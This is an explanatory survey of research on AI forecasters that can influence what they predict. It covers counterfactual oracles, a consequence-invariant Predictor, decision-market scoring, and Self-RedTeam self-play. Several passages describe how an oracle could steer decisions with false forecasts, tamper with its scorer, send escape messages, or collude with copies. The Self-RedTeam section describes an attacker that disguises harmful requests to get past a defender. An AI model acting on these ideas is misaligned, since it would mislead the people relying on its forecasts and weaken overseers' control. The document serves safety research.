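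If a company would earn a profit of 6 when nobody reads the forecast, the network learns to forecast 6. Once people read that forecast, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones. For the most profitable company, it forecasts 25, and publishing that forecast leads to a profit of 32.5.

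The oracle gives the wrong figure for the world its readers live in, though it isn't manipulating anyone. How much this matters depends on how strongly they react to the forecast, since an investor can correct for a small effect but might not notice a large one.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests a way to measure how far a forecast could shift the event it predicts. In a version without rewards, a model predicts the next item in a series of observations, and developers add a special symbol to mark when a forecast is erased before anyone sees it. They can then ask for one prediction with the symbol and one without it, and compare the two. Armstrong also argues that the counterfactual prediction, made with the symbol, is easier to interpret. It describes what would have happened if nobody had seen the forecast, whereas a self-confirming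 forecast could take almost any value.

Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the oracle's answer. Armstrong's forum contest for good questions attracted several questions of this kind. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions had the oracle say what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult piece of work themselves. If the answer were erased, people would do the work, and the scorer could compare their results with the answer.

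The paper also describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which still has a stake in the outcome but has less influence over it. It can choose only from a short list of answers, such as "pass" and "fail," so it can't write a persuasive message. But people always read its answer, and a forecast of failure can still drive patients away. The design suits questions whose best answer doesn't change when people learn it. Splitting a long answer between two such oracles can also be unsafe, because each might supply half of a dangerous message.

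### Oracles that read one another

Erasing one oracle's answer does not hide other oracles' answers. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if nobody will read its own forecast, but its answer still accounts for people reading the other oracle's forecast.

Suppose that when one oracle's forecast is erased, the market reacts to the other's. Take the company with an unread profit of 6. If the second oracle forecasts 6, the profit will be 7.8, so the first learns to forecast 7.8. The second then learns to forecast 8.88, the first moves to 9.53, and both approach the self-confirming forecast of 10.5. If only one forecast can confirm itself, this convergence makes the oracles more accurate about the real world. But a market might rise after a forecast of a rise and fall after a forecast of a fall. The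 oracles could then settle on either forecast without anyone having chosen between them.

A single oracle can cause the same problem if people repeat a question after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this, because the oracle would then take the effects of its second answer into account when giving its first. Rubi and Johannes doubt that users would obey, since people who want an answer can always rephrase the question.

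One reader of *Oracle paper*, a forum post announcing the design, suggested that the oracle should assume people will ignore all its future answers too. The reply was that its forecasts would then describe an extremely unlikely world. If erasures happen 1% of the time, three in a row happen once in a million, and by then the users would be frustrated and might behave oddly. The preferred alternative was to make erasures rarer, so that people would have less reason to ask again.

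Rival firms could agree to use the same random draw, so that they all erase their oracles' answers in the same episodes. Without an agreement, two firms that each erase 1% of answers independently would both do so in only one of every 10,000 episodes on average. Rubi and Johannes conclude that a complete solution needs forecasts about a world where oracles don't and can't exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because no episode can show what would happen there. That world might also differ too much from ours for forecasts about it to be useful.

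### Rare erasures and scarce data

Every erasure deprives someone of an answer, but making erasures rarer leaves the oracle with less to learn from. An oracle that is asked 1,000 questions a year, with a 1% erasure rate, gets about ten scored forecasts, and each score arrives only when the trial ends.

When erased episodes are rare, the incentive to be accurate is also weaker. In the drug example, the honest forecast scores only 0.0004 points more per episode than the inflated one. If optimistic forecasts earned an extra 0.001 points when people read them, perhaps because user ratings had leaked into the training data, the adviser would score higher by saying 0.9. Developers can avoid this by training only on erased episodes, as in the company experiment, instead of including the others with a reward of zero.

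Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. In supervised learning, a model learns to match known correct answers, or labels. Here the label is the trial's result, and the model's forecast must not affect it. Training is online, meaning it continues while the model is in use, so the model can adapt as drugs and diseases change. Erasure means that an episode has been randomly selected for training.

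The episodes that count are selected after the model has answered. If the model can't predict which ones they will be, it can't answer them differently from the rest. Dai quotes Paul Christiano, who had proposed a similar scheme, as saying that this gives a formal guarantee that training data and ordinary use look the same to the model. A model trained only on old trials has no such guarantee, and might fail on a new kind of drug. But the guarantee covers only the model's answers, and an answer that is harmless in a sealed file may do harm once investors act on it.

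Developers could do most of the training on old trials, which is much cheaper, and then add erasures. Rubi and Johannes point out that erased episodes are still useful because they include questions on which people would normally have acted on the forecast. The model learns from these to answer as if no one will act on its forecast, which it can't learn from old data.

### Tampering with the scorer

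The scorer is a physical machine, and a capable oracle might interfere with it. Alex Turner, lead author of the power-seeking theorems, objected in a reply to Dai that making the scorer hard to hack just repeats the problem of confining the oracle, because developers would still be running "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you."

Dai suggested storing the forecast in isolated memory until the result is known, then computing the distance between the two numbers. Christiano replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, wouldn't specifically teach a model to hack this calculation. Gradient descent adjusts the model to reduce its measured error on each example, and doesn't search for ways to break the measurement. A model might still acquire the goal of getting a low recorded error, but Christiano treated that as a separate problem about what goals training produces.

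Dai argued that training couldn't distinguish a model that tries to bring its forecast close to the true result from one that tries to make the machine record a small error, because the two would behave identically in every episode without tampering. Even the first model could make its forecast correct by breaking out and changing the trial. Developers would need a model that acts as if it had no influence over the result even when it does, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent."

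Dai also listed dangers that erasure doesn't address. An oracle might predict that a hostile government or AI will later seize control of its scorer, and give the answers that the new controller would reward. For these reasons, Dai considers it wrong or misleading to call the design "both safe and useful," as the original paper does.

### Later questions and correlated copies

The reward argument assumes that the oracle cares only about the current episode. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested that the oracle could get around the design by answering every question with a message that would free it, then waiting for somebody to read the message. The reply was that the episode ends before anyone reads it, so an oracle that maximizes its reward for that episode gains nothing. The commenter asked whether this just assumes good behavior. It does assume that developers can give the oracle a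 goal limited to one episode.

Rubi and Johannes describe an oracle that wants the highest total score over its lifetime. It would want many easy questions if scores are positive, and few or none if they are negative, as with the Brier score. It could distort its answers to bring about either outcome, even if it were scored only on predictions about a world in which nobody read its answers.

Limiting the goal to one episode may not be enough if an oracle treats its own choices as evidence about similar systems. Another commenter on *Oracle paper* imagined an oracle reasoning that if it writes an escape message, earlier oracles like it probably did too. One of those might already be free and might release the current oracle in the moments before its episode ends. Writing the message doesn't cause the release, but it raises the oracle's estimate that the release will happen.

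This objection applies only to oracles that make decisions in an unusual way, and Rubi and Johannes hope that training will produce oracles that consider only what their answers cause. They can't guarantee this, because both kinds of oracle would give the same answers during training.

### What training leaves open

Training on past events has the same weakness. No forecast affected the outcomes in those data, so several ways of forecasting fit them equally well. The model might learn to predict what will happen once people read its answer, or what would happen if it gave no answer. It might also predict what would happen if people read some other oracle's answer, without treating that oracle as itself.

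A model that predicts the real world may have to choose between self-confirming forecasts. Suppose that an event would have an 80% chance of happening if the model forecast 80%, and a 30% chance if it forecast 30%. A model that maximizes its expected Brier score would report 80%, because its expected score would be −0.16 rather than −0.21. A model that just reports its estimate has no preference between the two. Rubi and Johannes think that training might favor just reporting the estimate, since working out which report scores best takes extra computation and makes no difference during training.

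Random erasures reward a model for predicting what would happen if nobody read its forecast. This limits how the model might arrive at its answers, but doesn't fully determine it. The model may know that people usually read its forecasts and treat the question as a hypothetical, just as a person can say who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. Such a model could still use its answer to impress the listener. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle safer if it doesn't know that it can affect anything, but removing that knowledge is difficult and might make its forecasts worse.

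The answer also depends on the learning method. One participant in the discussion with Dai described a method that scrambles a model whenever it fails and leaves it unchanged when it succeeds. After many episodes, the surviving model would probably be one that arranges its own future success, even though the method evaluates only one episode at a time. Dai replied that gradient descent should work against this, because it penalizes any loss of accuracy in the current episode. Another participant thought that models that pursue success beyond the current episode might still emerge if they were simpler or easier to find.

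### A Predictor with no feedback from deployment

A counterfactual oracle still learns from what happens while it is in use. The AI safety organization LawZero has proposed cutting off that feedback altogether. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the Predictor, the central part of a design called Scientist AI. The Predictor gives probabilities for statements about the world. Developers train it toward the Bayesian posterior, which is the set of probabilities that follow from a prior (a starting set of beliefs) and a fixed set of data.

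Nothing that happens after release affects the training run that produced the Predictor. Developers must not reward it for the consequences of its forecasts, or choose between saved versions by checking which one's forecasts came true. Otherwise they might pick a version whose optimistic forecasts came true because they had rescued several drug trials. Developers can add the new results to the data for a later training run, so the Predictor adapts to a changing world only when they train it again.

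The design also labels the training data as claims or facts. It treats a press release saying that a drug works as the company's claim, and the Predictor must estimate separately whether the drug works. Direct measurements and proofs count as facts. Bengio and colleagues intend the labels to stop the Predictor from imitating the goals and flattery in human writing, because it treats them as behavior to explain.

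Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Suppose that publishing a forecast q would make the real chance of a pass 0.3 + 0.6q. The Predictor can calculate that publishing 0.7 would lead to 0.72, and that 0.75 would remain correct once published. A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to publish. If several forecasts would confirm themselves, the scaffold must choose by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Someone still has to decide which outcome is better, but that decision is written in readable code instead of depending on what the model learned.

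### Shuffling the future

Bengio and colleagues call the absence of this feedback consequence-invariance, and they define it with shuffles. A shuffle σ is a one-to-one relabeling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves every event's probability under the prior. Let Q(y | x) be the probability that the Predictor gives to y when x holds. The Predictor is consequence-invariant if

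Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle and every question it can answer. Write σQ for the Predictor with its answers shuffled in this way. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is just as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′.

For example, suppose two identical hospitals are equally likely to host a trial, and a forecast can change which one is chosen. A shuffle can swap the two hospitals. If developers rewarded Predictors for sending trials to the first hospital, the swap would change the rewards, so the training would fail the test.

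A Predictor that answers 0.5 to every question is consequence-invariant, so consequence-invariance alone gives no incentive to be accurate. The training loss provides that incentive, because it is zero only when the Predictor matches the posterior. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is also consequence-invariant. An untrained network almost certainly isn't, so they impose the condition on the training process rather than on every Predictor it produces.

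The main example involves self-fulfilling forecasts. A marker moves one step left or right along a line, and its chance of moving right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 1/4 and 3/4. An ordinary forecaster could steer the marker anywhere without losing accuracy. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must treat them alike. If it forecasts 0.6 at position 3, it must forecast 0.4 at position −3, and at 0 it must forecast 0.5. It therefore can't steer the marker toward position 5 from every starting point, because that would require a forecast above 0.5 at 0.

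The forecaster could still steer the marker toward 0, which is its own mirror image. The result also depends on a prior that treats all possible published forecasts as equally likely. Real outcomes may have few useful mirror images. For example, a drug's passing and failing can't be swapped if one has a 70% chance and the other 30%. Shuffles can rearrange the chance events behind the trial, but the rearranged outcomes may not match anything people can ask about. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but don't analyze it.

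### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

Training without feedback could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit this risk, the scaffold has a guardrail that withholds a forecast if the Predictor itself estimates that publishing it would raise the odds of some specified harm too much. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, according to the posterior, releasing it would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit even with the guardrail.

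Bengio and colleagues prove that at every step of training

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C·R

R is the highest share of dangerous Predictors in any group when untrained Predictors are grouped by training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share among Predictors with similar losses. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof only averages over the groups, so the conclusion depends on whether R and C are really small.

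The paper argues that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 dangerous replies to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of making all 10,000 would be 10 to the power of −20,000, but errors are rarely independent. A single false belief, such as that flattery never hurts anyone, could produce all of them. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper acknowledges that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors coincide with patterns that networks easily fall into.

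The argument that C is small relies on consequence-invariance. Since training never rewards harmful consequences, it could favor dangerous Predictors only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something it does reward, such as coherence or fit to the data. The paper offers no way to calculate either number in practice.

Bengio and colleagues answer several objections. One is that a capable network might develop a hidden goal that nobody rewarded. They reply that it would still have to make the coordinated errors that they expect to be rare, so this answer is only as strong as the case for R. Another is that the network's answers may not reflect what it internally believes. The design makes the network break its reasoning into statements and give each a probability, which exposes only the beliefs it can put into words. A third objection is that competitive systems must act as well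 as predict. They reply that developers can put the acting in the scaffold, but they don't analyze the safety of agents built that way.

The paper offers a simpler argument for readers who doubt the bound. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so releasing it is safe if releasing the posterior behind the guardrail would be safe. The safety of releasing the posterior is a further assumption, because many forecasts that each add an acceptable risk could together add too much. Even a perfect Predictor would miss any hazard that the data didn't reveal.

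The guarantees cover one Predictor at a time, and the paper leaves open what happens when several interact, as the two counterfactual oracles did over semiconductor prices. The labeling system exists only as a list of requirements. Researchers could test the central claim, that dangerous Predictors are rare, by training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

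## Can an adviser predict the results of options without steering the choice?

People often ask for forecasts because they have to choose between options. Suppose a company can afford to test only one of two drugs. It asks the adviser how likely each drug is to pass if the company tests it, and will then test the drug with the higher probability. The adviser can steer the choice through these conditional forecasts, even though each one takes the company's decision as given and so seems to avoid the problem of performative prediction. Nobody will ever learn whether the adviser's forecast for the untested drug was right.

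Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 how this arrangement rewards dishonesty. In their example, which Hudson retells in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), drug A has a 50% chance of passing and drug B has a 25% chance. The company uses the logarithmic scoring rule, which is also strictly proper. The adviser's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Drug the company tests | Expected score |
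|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | −0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | −0.56 |

The adviser gives a falsely pessimistic forecast for drug A so that the company will test drug B, whose result is easier to predict. The adviser is not penalized for the false forecast because the company never tests A.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this steering when one adviser makes all the forecasts and the company always takes the option that looks best. Under a symmetric rule, an accurate prediction of failure earns as much as an equally accurate prediction of success. The company could instead let the adviser choose the drug and pay it a share of the profit. The adviser would then have a reason to pick the better drug, but it would also have a large stake in the trial's outcome. Hudson adds that this approach requires people to put a value on every outcome, which is difficult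 when they care about more than profit.

A later version of *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a case in which steering would lead to deaths. A hospital gives extra care to intensive-care patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring single forecast is 70%, which is just low enough for the hospital to withhold the care. If the hospital asks for conditional forecasts instead, the adviser scores best by forecasting 90% without extra care and an even higher risk with it, so the hospital again withholds the care.

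### Choosing by lottery

In a decision market, many experts take turns revising a public forecast of what would happen under each option. Each expert earns the score of its own forecast minus the score of the previous one. Forecasts for options that aren't chosen aren't scored.

Experts in a decision market can gain by steering the choice even if they don't care how predictable the result is. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers, here called Ann and Ben. The market gives Ann a 60% chance of finishing a project on time and Ben an 80% chance. An expert agrees about Ben but thinks Ann's chance is 70%. If the expert only corrects Ann's forecast, the manager still hires Ben and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also pushes Ben's forecast below 70%, the manager hires Ann and the expert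 is rewarded for correcting her forecast.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to choose by lottery. The decision maker gives every option a positive probability, which can depend on the forecasts, and divides the score by the probability of the option it draws. Let d(a) be the probability of drawing option a, Q(o | a) the expert's belief that outcome o will follow, and s(P, o) an ordinary proper score for the forecast P. The expert's expected score is

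Σₐ d(a) · Σₒ Q(o | a) · s(Pₐ, o)/d(a) = Σₐ Σₒ Q(o | a) · s(Pₐ, o)

The probability d(a) cancels, so the expert expects the same total as if the company tested every drug and scored every forecast. The expert therefore gains nothing by changing the lottery's odds. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that experts don't need to know the odds, as long as they trust that every option has a chance of being chosen.

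Suppose the company tests the better-looking drug with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. An adviser that reports honestly expects a total of −1.26. If it instead says A has a 20% chance, the company will probably test B, but the adviser's expected total falls to −1.48. Unlike the fair coin in a randomized reward, this lottery removes the adviser's preference between options and keeps its incentive to be accurate.

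Chen and colleagues prove that every option needs a positive probability of being chosen. If two experts disagree only about a drug that the company will certainly not test, any given set of forecasts has the same expected score for both, so no scoring rule can make each expert strictly prefer their own honest forecast.

The company must therefore sometimes test a drug that it expects to fail. It must also be able to pay for rare draws, since the score is multiplied by 100 when an option with a 1% probability is drawn. If the largest possible unscaled payment is 1 and the company's budget is 20, every option needs a probability of at least 5%, so no lottery fits the budget when there are more than 20 options.

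Dividing the score by a small probability also increases the adviser's stake in the result of the trial that follows. If the company draws drug B, which had a probability of 0.1, an adviser that forecast a 25% chance of B passing scores 11 points more if B fails than if it passes.

The company may also be unable to keep its promise. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who has just learned which developer is faster can't credibly commit to the risk of hiring the slower one. In AI training, rarely chosen options also leave AI developers short of data, as rare erasures do. Fifteen years after Chen and colleagues' paper, *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem.

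### Avoiding the lottery

In some settings, uncertainty about other people's reports can replace the lottery. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) considers a lender who asks people whether their neighbors will repay a loan. Suppose the lender lends only if the chance of repayment is above 60%, and scores recommenders only on loans it makes. Under one common scoring rule, a recommender who believes the chance is 50% earns nothing by saying so, but expects to earn 0.48 by claiming slightly more than 60%. The lender can remove this incentive to exaggerate by paying 0.52 whenever it refuses a loan, which is what an honest recommender who believes the chance is 60% would expect to earn if the loan were made.

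This payment alone gives the recommender no reason to distinguish a 20% chance from a 50% chance, since the lender refuses both loans. But if several people report at the same time, each report might matter, because none of them knows whether the others will tip the decision toward a loan. York and colleagues prove that honesty can then be strictly best, even though the lender always follows the combined forecast. Copies of one AI model might predict one another's reports too well for this to work.

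The company could also score the experts on private evidence it already has, rather than on the trial, as Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suggest in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*. Suppose the company has run a laboratory test that correctly indicates two-thirds of the time whether a drug will pass. It asks the experts to forecast the test result. An expert who gives the drug a 25% chance of passing should forecast a 42% chance of a positive test, and the company can work backward from that figure to the 25%.

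The test result already exists, so the experts' pay doesn't depend on which drug the company chooses or on how the trial ends. In simulations, agents trained this way did about as well as a calculation that used everyone's information. The method requires that the company's evidence be independent of the experts' evidence, that the company report it honestly, and that nobody who knows the result collude with the experts. A company without its own evidence can buy evidence from one expert for a share of the profit and bar that expert from forecasting.

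### Scoring advisers against each other

Hudson's solution keeps the real outcome as the test of accuracy but uses at least two advisers. Each adviser earns its own score minus the average score of the others. With two advisers and a chosen option a, the first one's score is

S₁ = s(P₁ₐ, o) − s(P₂ₐ, o)

and the second one's is the negative of that. If the company picks a drug whose result is hard to predict, both advisers' ordinary scores fall by the same amount, so neither gains from steering the company toward an easier one.

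Hudson combines this score with an optimistic decision rule. For each option, the company considers only the most favorable forecast, and then it picks the best option. In the example with two drugs, if both advisers are honest about B, the expected scores are:

| First adviser on A | Second adviser on A | Drug the company tests | First adviser's score | Second adviser's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
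| 0.5 | 0.5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | A | −0.22 | +0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | B | 0 | 0 |

The last row isn't stable, because either adviser could gain 0.22 by switching to an honest forecast.

Hudson's main theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the company takes the option it would prefer if it knew the truth. Advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about that option. They have no incentive to lie about the other options, but they may have no incentive to be accurate about them either.

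The proof starts from the fact that an honest adviser never expects to score below its rivals' average. Since the scores add up to zero, each adviser can guarantee itself an expected score of at least zero, and in equilibrium none can expect more. If the advisers have exaggerated a bad drug's chances so much that the company will test it, one of them can expect a positive score by switching to an honest forecast, because a rival's exaggeration still determines the choice. If an adviser has instead understated the best drug's chances, a rival can report them honestly, get the company to test that drug, and again expect a positive score, so neither case can be an equilibrium.

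When the two advisers give the same forecast, each scores zero whether the drug passes or fails. In the honest equilibrium, their scores therefore don't depend on which drug is chosen or how its trial turns out, but each would still expect a lower score if it gave a false forecast for the chosen drug.

This protection covers only influence that works through the company's choice. In the earlier example, investors' reactions to a forecast of 0.9 raise a drug's chance from 0.7 to 0.9. An adviser that reports 0.9 against a rival's 0.7 would expect to gain 0.04 under the Brier score. To prevent this, the company would have to include the investors' reactions in its description of each option. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for forecasts about restaurants but not about dishes. The adviser can still steer the diner toward a cheap dish by predicting a disappointing meal.

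Detailed descriptions can create an enormous number of options, but the company can search them by repeatedly comparing one half with the other. Ten comparisons are enough for 1,024 options. Hudson also proves that one comparison can be enough if another forecaster first predicts which option the company will choose. The company then compares that option with all the rest.

A uniqueness theorem shows that any symmetric scoring rule with these properties must have this zero-sum form, apart from a term that depends only on the other advisers' reports. So developers are unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

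### When advisers disagree

A company may not want to follow the optimistic rule if that means ignoring an adviser's warning. With two advisers, it can average their forecasts instead if its preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With three or more, averaging can sustain a false consensus that no single adviser can overturn.

The company can also pick an adviser at random and follow its forecasts. Suppose both advisers give A a 20% chance. An adviser that switches to 50% has an even chance of being followed, so its expected gain is 0.11, half as much as under the optimistic rule but still enough to break the agreement. Hudson proves that this random rule has the same guarantee. In equilibrium, every adviser's forecasts favor the same option, so the company takes its preferred option whichever adviser it picks.

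If the company also wants accurate forecasts for options it probably won't take, it can randomize among those it finds acceptable. The advisers then have a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. Unlike in Chen and colleagues' lottery, the company never has to risk a disastrous option.

### A test in a toy world

Hudson tested the scoring method in a simulated world with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. Another network learned to make predictions, and a simulated decision maker favored actions with better predicted results. To encourage steering, the training accounted for how each prediction would change the decision.

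With ordinary scoring, the model became very accurate about whichever action the decision maker chose, because it steered the choice toward predictable actions. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. The worse the model's prediction for an action, the more training pushed it to steer the decision maker away from it, so the model never learned to predict that action better. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the decision maker's results kept improving.

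Zero-sum scoring also reduced steering in a model that had already learned to steer. It worked best when Hudson generated two slightly different predictions by randomly switching off parts of the network. This version removed more of the steering than training that only stopped rewarding steering. Hudson suggests that small differences between the predictions created an incentive for the more accurate one to get its action chosen.

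The experiment shows that the method can work when training directly rewards steering, but its world was tiny and its predictions were lists of numbers. A language model that advises a company can also steer the choice by arguing, flattering or leaving things out.

### What the advisers know and want

The theorem assumes that the advisers share the same knowledge. If they don't, one can gain by lying. Suppose both advisers think that drug A has a 50% chance. The first thinks that B has a 25% chance and expects the second to say 35%. If the company averages their forecasts and both are honest, it tests A and both score zero. But if the first adviser says that A has a 5% chance, A's average falls to 27.5%, below B's 30%. The company then tests B, and the first adviser expects to gain 0.01 under the Brier score. This is the same trick as in the developer market. Using the same model for both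 advisers makes large differences in knowledge less likely, and small differences didn't lead to dishonesty in Hudson's experiment.

Two advisers can't both gain from colluding, since their scores add up to zero, but neither has to lose by it. If both say that A has a 20% chance, each scores zero, as it would if both were honest. The only deterrent is the 0.22 that either could gain by breaking the agreement, and two copies of a model that expect to make the same choice might not try to break it.

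In *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026) are more optimistic about copies. They argue that one model without memory can play both roles without acquiring an incentive to collude. They also extend zero-sum scoring to the question of which outcomes a forecast should cover. In their example, a company choosing between old and new software can safely combine the outcomes "meets target" and "exceeds target," but if it also combines minor and major failures, it wrongly switches to the new software, whose failures are mostly major.

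A single adviser has no general incentive to point this out, so the proposed method adds a second. The first adviser gives the simplest list of outcomes it can, and the second may split those outcomes into more specific ones. If the split changes the company's decision, the second adviser wins points from the first. The first therefore does best with the simplest list that leads to a decision no further detail could change.

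Hudson and colleagues tested the idea by having language models choose tests that a weaker model would use to compare two computer programs. Claude Opus 5 proposed nearly 14 tests on average when simply asked for tests. Prompts that explained the scoring game produced shorter lists and more accurate verdicts than ordinary requests for brief, relevant tests. They separately trained eight open models with the game's rewards, and six began proposing fewer tests, mostly with little loss of accuracy. These results concern the choice of useful information, so they don't show whether zero-sum scoring would stop a language model from steering a decision through false forecasts.

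### Advisers with their own interests

All these methods assume that an adviser cares only about its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies experts who also care about the decision. For example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor rents it.

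Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the forecast is above 50%, and the rental is worth 0.1 points to the forecaster. The forecaster believes the chance of rain is 40%. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of −0.24. A forecast just above 50% has an expected score of about −0.25, but the rental adds 0.1, which brings the total to about −0.15, so the forecaster lies. The mayor can prevent this by deducting 0.1 from the forecaster's score whenever she rents the hall.

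Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty optimal pays a proper score minus whatever the expert gains from the decision. The weather example is easier than the drug example because the mayor learns whether it rained, no matter what she decides.

An expert facing such a deduction might prefer to stay silent and hope for its favorite decision. To prevent this, the decision maker must compensate the expert enough to leave it at least as well off as that decision would. In the worst case, the compensation must equal the largest difference the decision could make to the expert. The decision maker need not compensate an expert with the same interests.

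The deduction also requires the mayor to know how much the forecaster benefits. If she knows each benefit only to within a range of width δ and always deducts the midpoint, the forecaster can gain at most δ by lying. Under the Brier score, a range of 0.01 limits the lie to 10 percentage points. A lie that small can change her decision only when the true chance is near 50%, where she has little to lose by choosing wrongly.

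A lottery doesn't remove this kind of interest. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues' remedy can't be used when the stake is the agent's own. In the lottery between the two drugs, saying that A has a 20% chance lowers the adviser's score by 0.22 points but raises B's chance of selection from 10% to 90%. The adviser gains by lying if it values B's selection at more than 0.28 points. Developers could deduct that value if they knew it, but an AI system may have acquired a preference in training that they have never measured.

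## What does swapping attacker and defender roles do?

Advisers and the people they advise can mislead each other. For example, someone might word a question so that a medical adviser gives advice that would endanger a patient. In security work, a red team looks for weaknesses like this and a blue team guards against them. AI developers now train models as both attackers and defenders.

Developers have usually alternated between attack and defense, searching a finished model for weaknesses, retraining it on the attacks they found, and then starting again. The attacker learns to exploit flaws that the next version no longer has, and the defender learns only about attacks that have already worked.

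### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, a method first released in June 2025, trains attacker and defender together, using a single model for both. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes a game that starts with a request, which is harmful in half of games and harmless in the other half. The model is prompted to act as the attacker and rewrite the request. A harmful request must stay harmful but get past the defender, and a harmless one must stay harmless but look suspicious. The same model, now prompted as an ordinary assistant, answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's reasoning.

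A separate classifier then judges whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal. If h is the reward for the harm label and r the reward for the refusal label, the main results are:

| Request | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − r | h + r |
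| Harmless | Helpful answer | h + r | −h − r |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − r | r − h |

The refusal reward keeps the defender from getting full marks by refusing everything.

The model plays both roles in the same game, so there is no need to assign them at random. But the attacker rewrites only half of the requests, and the rest go straight to the defender, so the attacker's turns make up only about a third of the training samples.

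### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The theorem behind Self-RedTeam is about a simpler zero-sum game with a single score. An unsafe answer scores −1 for the defender, and any safe answer, including a refusal, scores at least 0. According to the theorem, the defender in a Nash equilibrium answers every possible request safely.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the defender would answer some request unsafely. The attacker could then send that request every time, and the defender would score −1. In equilibrium the attacker does at least that well, so the defender must score −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it isn't playing its best strategy and this can't be an equilibrium.

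"Safely" here means that the scorer rates the answer as safe, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the scorer's ratings. The theorem also doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium.

Swapping roles also doesn't guarantee a helpful defender. Suppose refusals always score 0 and, for some request, no answer scores higher. If the attacker always sends that request and the defender refuses everything, they are in equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

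The real training adds rules to prevent this, and according to an appendix, the theorem still holds if these rules are treated as constraints on the players. But one rule forbids the defender from refusing harmless requests, which rules out the always-refusing defender that the proof relies on. The proof would need another fallback, such as a defender that refuses every harmful request and safely answers every harmless one, but a real model may not be able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

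### Learning from a total that never changes

If the rewards are exactly zero-sum, it may seem odd that one model can learn anything by playing both sides. Let J(a, d) be the defender's expected reward when the attacker has weights a and the defender has weights d. (Weights are the numbers that training adjusts.) The attacker expects −J(a, d). When one model with weights w plays both roles, its total is

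J(w, w) − J(w, w) = 0

This is true for every w, so a training method that tried to raise the total would have nothing to work with.

Self-RedTeam instead credits each turn with that role's own reward. If an attack works, training makes the attacker's words more likely and the defender's less likely. Each role's update treats the other role as fixed, so the combined push on the weights is

∂J/∂d − ∂J/∂a

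with both slopes measured at a = d = w. This is usually not zero.

Suppose the defender's reward is its skill at defending minus the attacker's skill at attacking. The defender's update raises defending skill, and the attacker's update raises attacking skill. If both rise by one point, the reward is unchanged, but the model has become better at both roles.

The attacker and defender updates conflict when both roles depend on the same trait. For example, willingness to write harmful text helps an attacker and hurts a defender, so a model can do well in both roles only if it behaves differently depending on which prompt it sees. Self-RedTeam helps the model do this by comparing each reward with the average for that role, a step its developers found critical.

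Like a debater with an assigned side, the model knows its role before it acts, so swapping roles in training doesn't make it indifferent within either role. Developers wouldn't want it to be indifferent between harmful and safe answers anyway, because the model they release should prefer safe ones. Neither role's reward depends on events outside the conversation, such as whether a drug passes its trial, so swapping roles doesn't affect an adviser's stake in those events.

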